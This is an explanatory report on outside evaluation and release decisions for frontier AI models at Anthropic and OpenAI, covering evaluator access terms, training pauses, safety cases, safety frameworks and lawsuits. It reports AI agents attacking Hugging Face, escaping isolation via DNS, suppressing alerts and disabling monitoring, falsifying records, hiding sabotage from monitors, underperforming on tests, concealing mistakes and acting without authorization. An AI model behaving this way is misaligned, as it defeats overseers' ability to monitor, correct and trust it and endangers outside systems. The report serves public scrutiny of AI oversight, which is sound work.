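One reason they give is that a model can cause harm before its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during one of OpenAI's own tests, and one of the earliest warnings had appeared during training two months before. An evaluator who waited for the release candidate would have seen none of this in time. Developers also use unreleased models to write much of their own software, so a model could sabotage that work for weeks before outsiders tested it.

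Training records can also show how a fault developed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, started writing notes instructing later versions of the model to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator with only the finished model might notice that it hides errors, but would find it hard to tell when this started or whether the training had rewarded it. Without that information, a developer may correct the model's behaviour on the tested examples without removing the cause.

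Results from earlier testing go out of date, so an outsider who publishes an alarming result from an early checkpoint could mislead people about the released model. This is a good reason to test again at the end, but a weak reason to skip earlier tests. METR's company-wide assessment avoids some of the problem because METR plans to repeat it periodically, whatever the developers are releasing.

### Why developers limit access

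Developers worry that outsiders will leak their secrets or lose them to thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but an evaluator with unreleased models or details of a company's defences is an obvious target.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks, according to the agency's report in NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. For example, if a developer found a new way to reward an agent for finishing long tasks, competitors would want to know how it worked, and so would an evaluator investigating why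 the agent lied about unfinished tasks.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may work for other companies. The company sometimes shares these details after an internal review if they are important enough.

Developers may also need time to fix a fault before an evaluator publishes it. A detailed account of how to get past a company's monitoring could help attackers, and future models could learn from it. This justifies a delay but not a permanent veto, because an evaluator can wait a few weeks and still publish the result.

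Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they were concerned about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

### METR's team at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised to take embedded evaluators. Altman spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed a voluntary document at the White House that commits them to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR.

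Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or, normally, model architecture. Anthropic's staff may share other information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it "cannot veto publication" but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as METR doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

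The six team members can't share their work with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents the team from showing a puzzling transcript to the METR specialist best able to explain it.

Few evaluators have terms this good. Anthropic has three levels of access, and METR is the only organisation at the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest. Evaluators at that level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. Anthropic starts new partners with less access to find out whether they can keep secrets and have enough skill and resources. It would consider giving SecureBio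 more access after the current review.

Anthropic has four requirements for people who evaluate frontier models: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. SecureBio's current terms don't meet the publishing requirement. The lowest level is best understood as a trial for evaluators, and a favourable report published by an evaluator at that level deserves less weight than one from METR's team.

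### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each has a different task.

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that it has not happened during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

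Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults.

The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic. "Open" marks a number or condition that the announcement leaves undefined.

| Arrangement | Staff and duration | Systems they can examine | Contact with employees | Publication and redaction |
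|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six; duration open | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessors have them; not customer data, privileged information or, normally, architecture | Employees may share information as with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | No veto; redactions in narrow, predefined categories, which METR may dispute publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six; four months | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant data and code, and monitoring records | Employees OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
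| OpenAI and METR | Staff and duration open | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | Open | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Staff approved by OpenAI; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only, with raw chains of thought; selected tests, many transcripts, and safety documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Transluce controls its report; OpenAI may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
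| OpenAI and Goodfire | Open | Models' internal workings during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Mainly for OpenAI; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

These terms could considerably affect what readers learn. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week during training. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, so readers would know that some information was missing but not what it was.

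*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. This is a serious limitation, because the case for embedded evaluation depends heavily on the risks of unreleased models, and the public will hear only about released ones. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. Transluce will also report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse, even though Transluce can't overrule a refusal.

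### Objections and the companies' replies

Several researchers complained that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that "nobody has access to internal Slack". She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

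An evaluator who can read internal chat may learn about a problem that nobody thought to report. For example, before the Hugging Face attack, an evaluator who received only the leaders' account of the July outage would not have heard about the agents' message board, though other staff knew about it. Lists of approved staff have a similar weakness, because the managers who choose the names may not know which engineer has seen something strange.

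If an employee who isn't on the list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This arrangement works poorly for an employee with a concern about a manager. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek formal statements about things they learn informally. It also said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assurance work, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. That is a reasonable defence of assessments with a narrow purpose, but Altman had promised something broader.

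Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. METR had argued that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI lets METR set its own priorities and follow up on what it finds within the chosen training run, but METR can't switch to another run that it considers more worrying.

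Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI set them up voluntarily and chose credible partners, but he agrees that they don't meet Altman's commitment. This seems fair. Apollo could learn much more in four months inside OpenAI than from another short test of a release candidate. Depending on what follows, though, the pilots could become a permanent substitute for employee-level access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

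Another objection, which applies to Anthropic as much as OpenAI, is that outside review teams are too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team of six to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while important material goes unread.

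A rough calculation supports him. Six people working 40 hours a week for four months have about 4,000 hours. At an hour per long transcript, they could read about 4,000 if they did nothing else. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks in a single test of GPT-6 Astra, so the six people could read fewer than 8% of that test's transcripts. The teams will have to read a sample or use AI agents to search the transcripts, as the Hugging Face investigators did with mixed results.

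But six people can be useful without reading everything, by asking how a safety claim could be false and looking for the evidence that would settle it. For instance, to check a claim that monitoring covers every internal agent, they could compare the list of running agents with the list of monitored ones, which might take an afternoon.

The teams may be hard to make much bigger. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation had struggled to hire enough researchers despite its success in raising money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If several developers want embedded teams at once, they will compete for the same few people, whom they also want to hire.

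Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their questions. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed to these terms voluntarily, so future access depends largely on the companies' goodwill unless a law requires it. An evaluator may therefore hesitate to publish a harsh but uncertain finding, even if its contract allows it.

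### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no funding from the large AI developers, although it accepts free access to their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so losing one developer's cooperation would hurt its research more than its finances. Transluce is also taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI will provide computing power, equipment and office space.

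Outside evaluators may be biased even if a company doesn't pay them, because they may share its assumptions and overlook the same dangers. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic, because both have ties to the AI safety movement.

METR's record is some evidence against the charge. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's risk report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions, and earlier METR research showing that people give poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic still gave METR employee-level access five months later.

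Accenture, the consulting company, has much closer business ties to the developer it will assess. Its AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for this first phase, although Anthropic's own requirements include financial independence. Anthropic thinks a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture would therefore not meet the standard that a group of evaluators argued for in an open letter, under which embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

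Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help with debugging may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not an independent audit.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

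In the weeks between Altman's promise and the pilots, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the firings, said, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes that report.

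Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor agents' reasoning.

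Balesni gives a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in an open letter that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be fired next.

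OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied firing the three researchers for raising safety concerns, and said it forgives mistakes that employees make in good faith. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives the full statement, in which OpenAI also agreed with the letter that it must remain possible to monitor models' reasoning. OpenAI did not disclose what the three had shared or with whom, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

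Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the published evidence. An employee who shares a document because his job seems to require it can still be breaking a rule, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively against people it finds troublesome. OpenAI has not shared the evidence for its more serious accusation, and Balesni has publicly invited it to put any specific concerns in writing.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI still signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November, but Korbak saw the restricted terms as confirmation that it was quietly abandoning Altman's promise.

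The dispute could also affect what staff tell embedded evaluators. Employees can learn from an approved list whether they may talk to an evaluator, but not how much they may say. After three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about sensitive information, a cautious employee could easily answer only the exact question and leave out anything the evaluator didn't know to ask about.

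## How do test findings affect the decision to release a model?

Testers report their findings, but senior managers and company committees decide how to respond. A finding is most likely to stop a release if the developer has already written down which results would stop it. Developers have written such rules for a few dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but have done much less for invented facts or flattery.

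### From a tester's report to a decision

In the first half of 2026 OpenAI let some of its staff use a model trained for very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not predicted. OpenAI withdrew the model from staff and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It then trained the model to take fewer actions without permission, added software that monitors whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. OpenAI found that models which improved on the new evaluations also behaved more safely in real use. This is encouraging, because a model can easily learn to pass a test without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

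Someone first has to decide that a report is serious. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Any employee can flag a case, and technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, which happened 11 months earlier, in October 2025, a model could not find a source for its answer, so it uploaded a file to a public website and tried to cite that.

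Some risk usually remains after a fix and a retest. Suppose an agent sometimes deletes files it should keep, and after the fix testers see no wrongful deletions in 300 relevant tasks. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If customers give the agent 10,000 such tasks a day, it could wrongly delete files up to 100 times a day. A monitor that stops nine out of ten of these deletions would reduce that to 10 a day. Testers can estimate these numbers, but someone still has to decide whether 10 a day is few enough, which depends on whose files they are and whether backups exist.

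### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the recommendation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the group's members as company leaders from different departments who advise on the safeguards a model needs. Management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight.

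This version of the framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still names the same two bodies. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. However, OpenAI writes only that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear which decisions the group has to see.

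*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, covers the other two companies' rules as they stood in 2025. Anthropic sent high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. Under its framework, Google DeepMind sent response plans to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The framework did not specify which council would prevail if they disagreed.

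None of these arrangements gives an individual tester a veto, but failing a test can in effect stop a model if managers have agreed that the model must pass it. For example, Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff could use it. After the GPT-4o flattery episode, OpenAI also promised that testers' impressions could be grounds for blocking a release, but testers still have to persuade a manager. A tester who expects a particular fault would therefore do well to get managers to agree on a pass mark before testing starts, when nobody yet knows whether it will delay the launch.

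### Thresholds for dangers, judgement for reliability

OpenAI sets formal thresholds only for abilities whose risks meet five criteria. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

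Each area has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it.

Ordinary unreliability would rarely meet the five criteria. A model that misstates a drug dose could kill a patient, but people and websites already make such mistakes, so the risk isn't new. OpenAI deals with honesty mainly through its Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026 to make honesty and transparency one of five central values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. Full compliance therefore can't have been a condition of releasing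 them.

A numerical limit on errors would be hard to choose. A limit of 5% on answers with a major error would have blocked GPT-5.2 (5.8%) and left users with GPT-5.1 (8.8%). A rule that each model must be at least as accurate as its predecessor would have allowed GPT-5.2 but blocked GPT-5.1. The second rule seems more sensible, although a developer might reasonably accept slightly more factual errors for a large improvement in how a model treats people in distress. Product managers need some freedom to make such choices, but at present they can make them without telling anyone what they traded away.

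### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It confirmed the finding on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

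OpenAI tested this with automated benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, staff made another version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Besides the browser attack, experts saw Astra combine several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

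These examples involve fewer systems than the "many" in the first condition. But OpenAI was right to be cautious, because waiting for Astra to break into many more would have made the threshold useless as a warning.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards covered the risk of criminals using Astra and the risk of Astra attacking something on its own initiative. To test the second risk, staff gave Astra the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems. Astra never tried to attack them, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of tests.

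The score of zero is a large improvement, but it comes from only one test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in the UK AISI's simulations. These attacks reach a target through software it depends on. The two results come from different tests, so both could be correct. Together, they suggest that Astra learned to avoid some kinds of forbidden attack better than others.

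OpenAI also released Astra knowing that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to, it could underperform on evaluations without being caught. It could also sometimes hide sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI points out that these results come mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. That is a fair defence, but monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on when it decided to release the model.

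OpenAI's leaders approved the launch but at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. They planned to give defenders wider access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refused a broader range of requests from accounts that looked risky. Software also monitored for unauthorized actions and could stop a task. The company warned that this might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

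Outsiders had little chance to examine the case for releasing Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI would not give a release date. Two days later, OpenAI released the model and the system card containing the detailed results. OpenAI does not appear to have published the advisory group's recommendation or said whether anyone in the group disagreed.

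### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company made the decision because the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was not always honest about its actions, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

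According to Mint, GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved in one respect, as it was less "lazy" when a task became difficult. This improvement may be connected to its faults, because a model that has learned to keep going is also more likely to do so when it should stop and ask. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done.

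OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no High or Critical capability threshold for deception, so the decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes stop a release over behaviour for which it has no published limit. Stopping the release also had a commercial cost, since Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier. OpenAI still planned to train the same base model further and use it in later versions.

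The press reports describe researchers' concerns but don't identify who made the decision. OpenAI also does not appear to have published GPT-6.1's scores or the standard it missed. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, so OpenAI accepted some decline in honest reporting. GPT-6.1 may have been much less honest, or its tendency to exceed its authorization may have been the deciding factor. Without the scores, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it applied the same standard to both models.

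### Pauses in training

Developers can also stop work on a model because of test findings, long before they have to decide whether to release it. OpenAI stopped work several times in the second half of 2026.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What it required before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | A check of each kind of work, and often stronger isolation |
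| Between the incident and 18 August, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Tougher defences, attacks on those defences by testers, and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements |
| After an incident on 20 September, for 11 days | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Further precautions |

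OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges great cost and delays to research. It estimates that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

In the September incident, an agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. It got through a gap in the handling of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. Under the rules OpenAI adopted in August, staff should pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. Either this alert did not count as severe, or staff took much longer than the rules allow.

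OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a command to stop. This would not have helped on 27 June, when staff chose to let ExploitGym continue. In September, too, making the decision probably caused the delay.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for large reinforcement learning runs, with the long-term aim of writing a safety case for such runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. The writer of a safety case has to begin with a claim and show why the evidence is enough to support it, whereas a system card can report many good results without explaining what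 conclusion they support.

For example, a developer might claim that no agent in a training run can do damage through the internet. It could support this by claiming that the agents' isolated computers have no route to the internet, that monitors would notice an escape, and that staff would stop the run before an escaped agent did any harm. Each of these narrower claims needs its own evidence. Testers could have strong models try to escape, and managers could run drills to see how quickly staff respond. A reviewer could then look for gaps, perhaps by asking for a list of every service that sends traffic out of the system, which should have included DNS before 20 September.

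*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes OpenAI's three-part guidelines. For alignment, people and AI agents should check training data for tasks that reward cheating. Developers should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level that blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because a model rewarded for acceptable reasoning could learn to hide unacceptable reasoning.

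To improve containment, developers should have their own unfinished models attack the isolated systems, and should store records where nobody can change them. Storing records this way is a sensible response to the falsified records in the Hugging Face investigation, but it won't help if an agent falsifies a tool's result before the system saves it. Monitoring software should watch the models live, alert a person and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

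The guidelines also call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. They include a dissent step, in which people explain before the run begins how it could go wrong. Mowshowitz would also let the board and ordinary technical staff stop a run, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. He also wants developers to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. This would have been useful before the Hugging Face attack, when there were weeks of warnings but little damage.

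Mowshowitz's more basic worry is that a list of risks covers only what its writers have thought of. He still thinks OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it did everything on the list.

It is unclear how binding the guidelines are. In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the guidelines did not cover internal or public deployment. In November, it reported that it had introduced safety cases. Neither statement establishes that OpenAI must stop a training run if the run's safety case is weak.

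It is also becoming harder to argue that a model is safe to release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three main types of argument in safety cases for frontier AI: that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. OpenAI can't argue that Astra is unable to do serious harm by hacking, so it has to rely on safeguards and on the model's good behaviour. Astra's ability to evade monitors weakens the evidence for both.

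### How much the written frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues of the nonprofit SaferAI also scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They rated each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They accompanied each of the 780 scores with relevant quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

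| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest in governance, which is also where companies could improve most easily. Appointing a senior officer responsible for risk requires no scientific breakthrough, yet the median score for having one was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that it was unclear who had the final say or a veto, and that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development.

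The study's criteria for finding unknown risks concern open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers nobody has listed in advance. Most companies scored close to zero because their frameworks hardly commit them to it. They may still do this testing, but they could cut back on it without breaking their own rules.

The scores require some caution. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective. The standard they used comes from earlier work led by one of the study's co-authors. A company can also keep a promise it never wrote down, or break one that earned a high score. The results also predate the changes of 2026, including OpenAI's new training rules. But the study is good evidence that outsiders could have held the companies to little at the time.

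### What the law requires

Written frameworks matter more now because some laws refer to them. Stelling and colleagues identified two such laws in December 2025. The EU AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. These companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal deployment. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

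Neither law requires a regulator to approve a model before release. The California rule also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company that promises outside testers six weeks with every model could be fined for giving them four, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate" testing. The EU's criteria should reduce this problem if the AI Office applies them strictly.

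In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with both laws. OpenAI says the document applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, and acknowledges that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. The document covers released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. This limit could matter a good deal, because the Hugging Face attack came from models that were being tested before any release.

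The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also includes a promise of outside assessment. OpenAI cites its agreements with embedded evaluators as one way it keeps that promise, according to ITPro. But a company that ended such an agreement early would face political embarrassment and no fine under the accord.

Reliability failures can also have legal consequences, even though no safety framework sets a limit for them. At least eight US states are suing OpenAI over harm to users, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and pretended to be compassionate. OpenAI said it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model. If the states win, developers may start treating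 bad advice and flattery as reasons to delay a release, because a court could later ask what the tests had shown.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over how it develops and tests models. His office alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

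California alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is self-reported and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

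OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour, citing its technical reports, the independent reports and its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court held both named defendants liable and counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and the court to order changes in how the company operates. Such an order could affect testing much more than the fines, because a judge could require safeguards that OpenAI can now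 adopt or drop as it chooses.

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Bonta cites its disclosure that agents used inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also accuses OpenAI of lacking transparency. A company that sees its own reports quoted in a lawsuit may investigate less or publish less. The court could discourage this by treating concealment as worse than a fault the company found and reported promptly.
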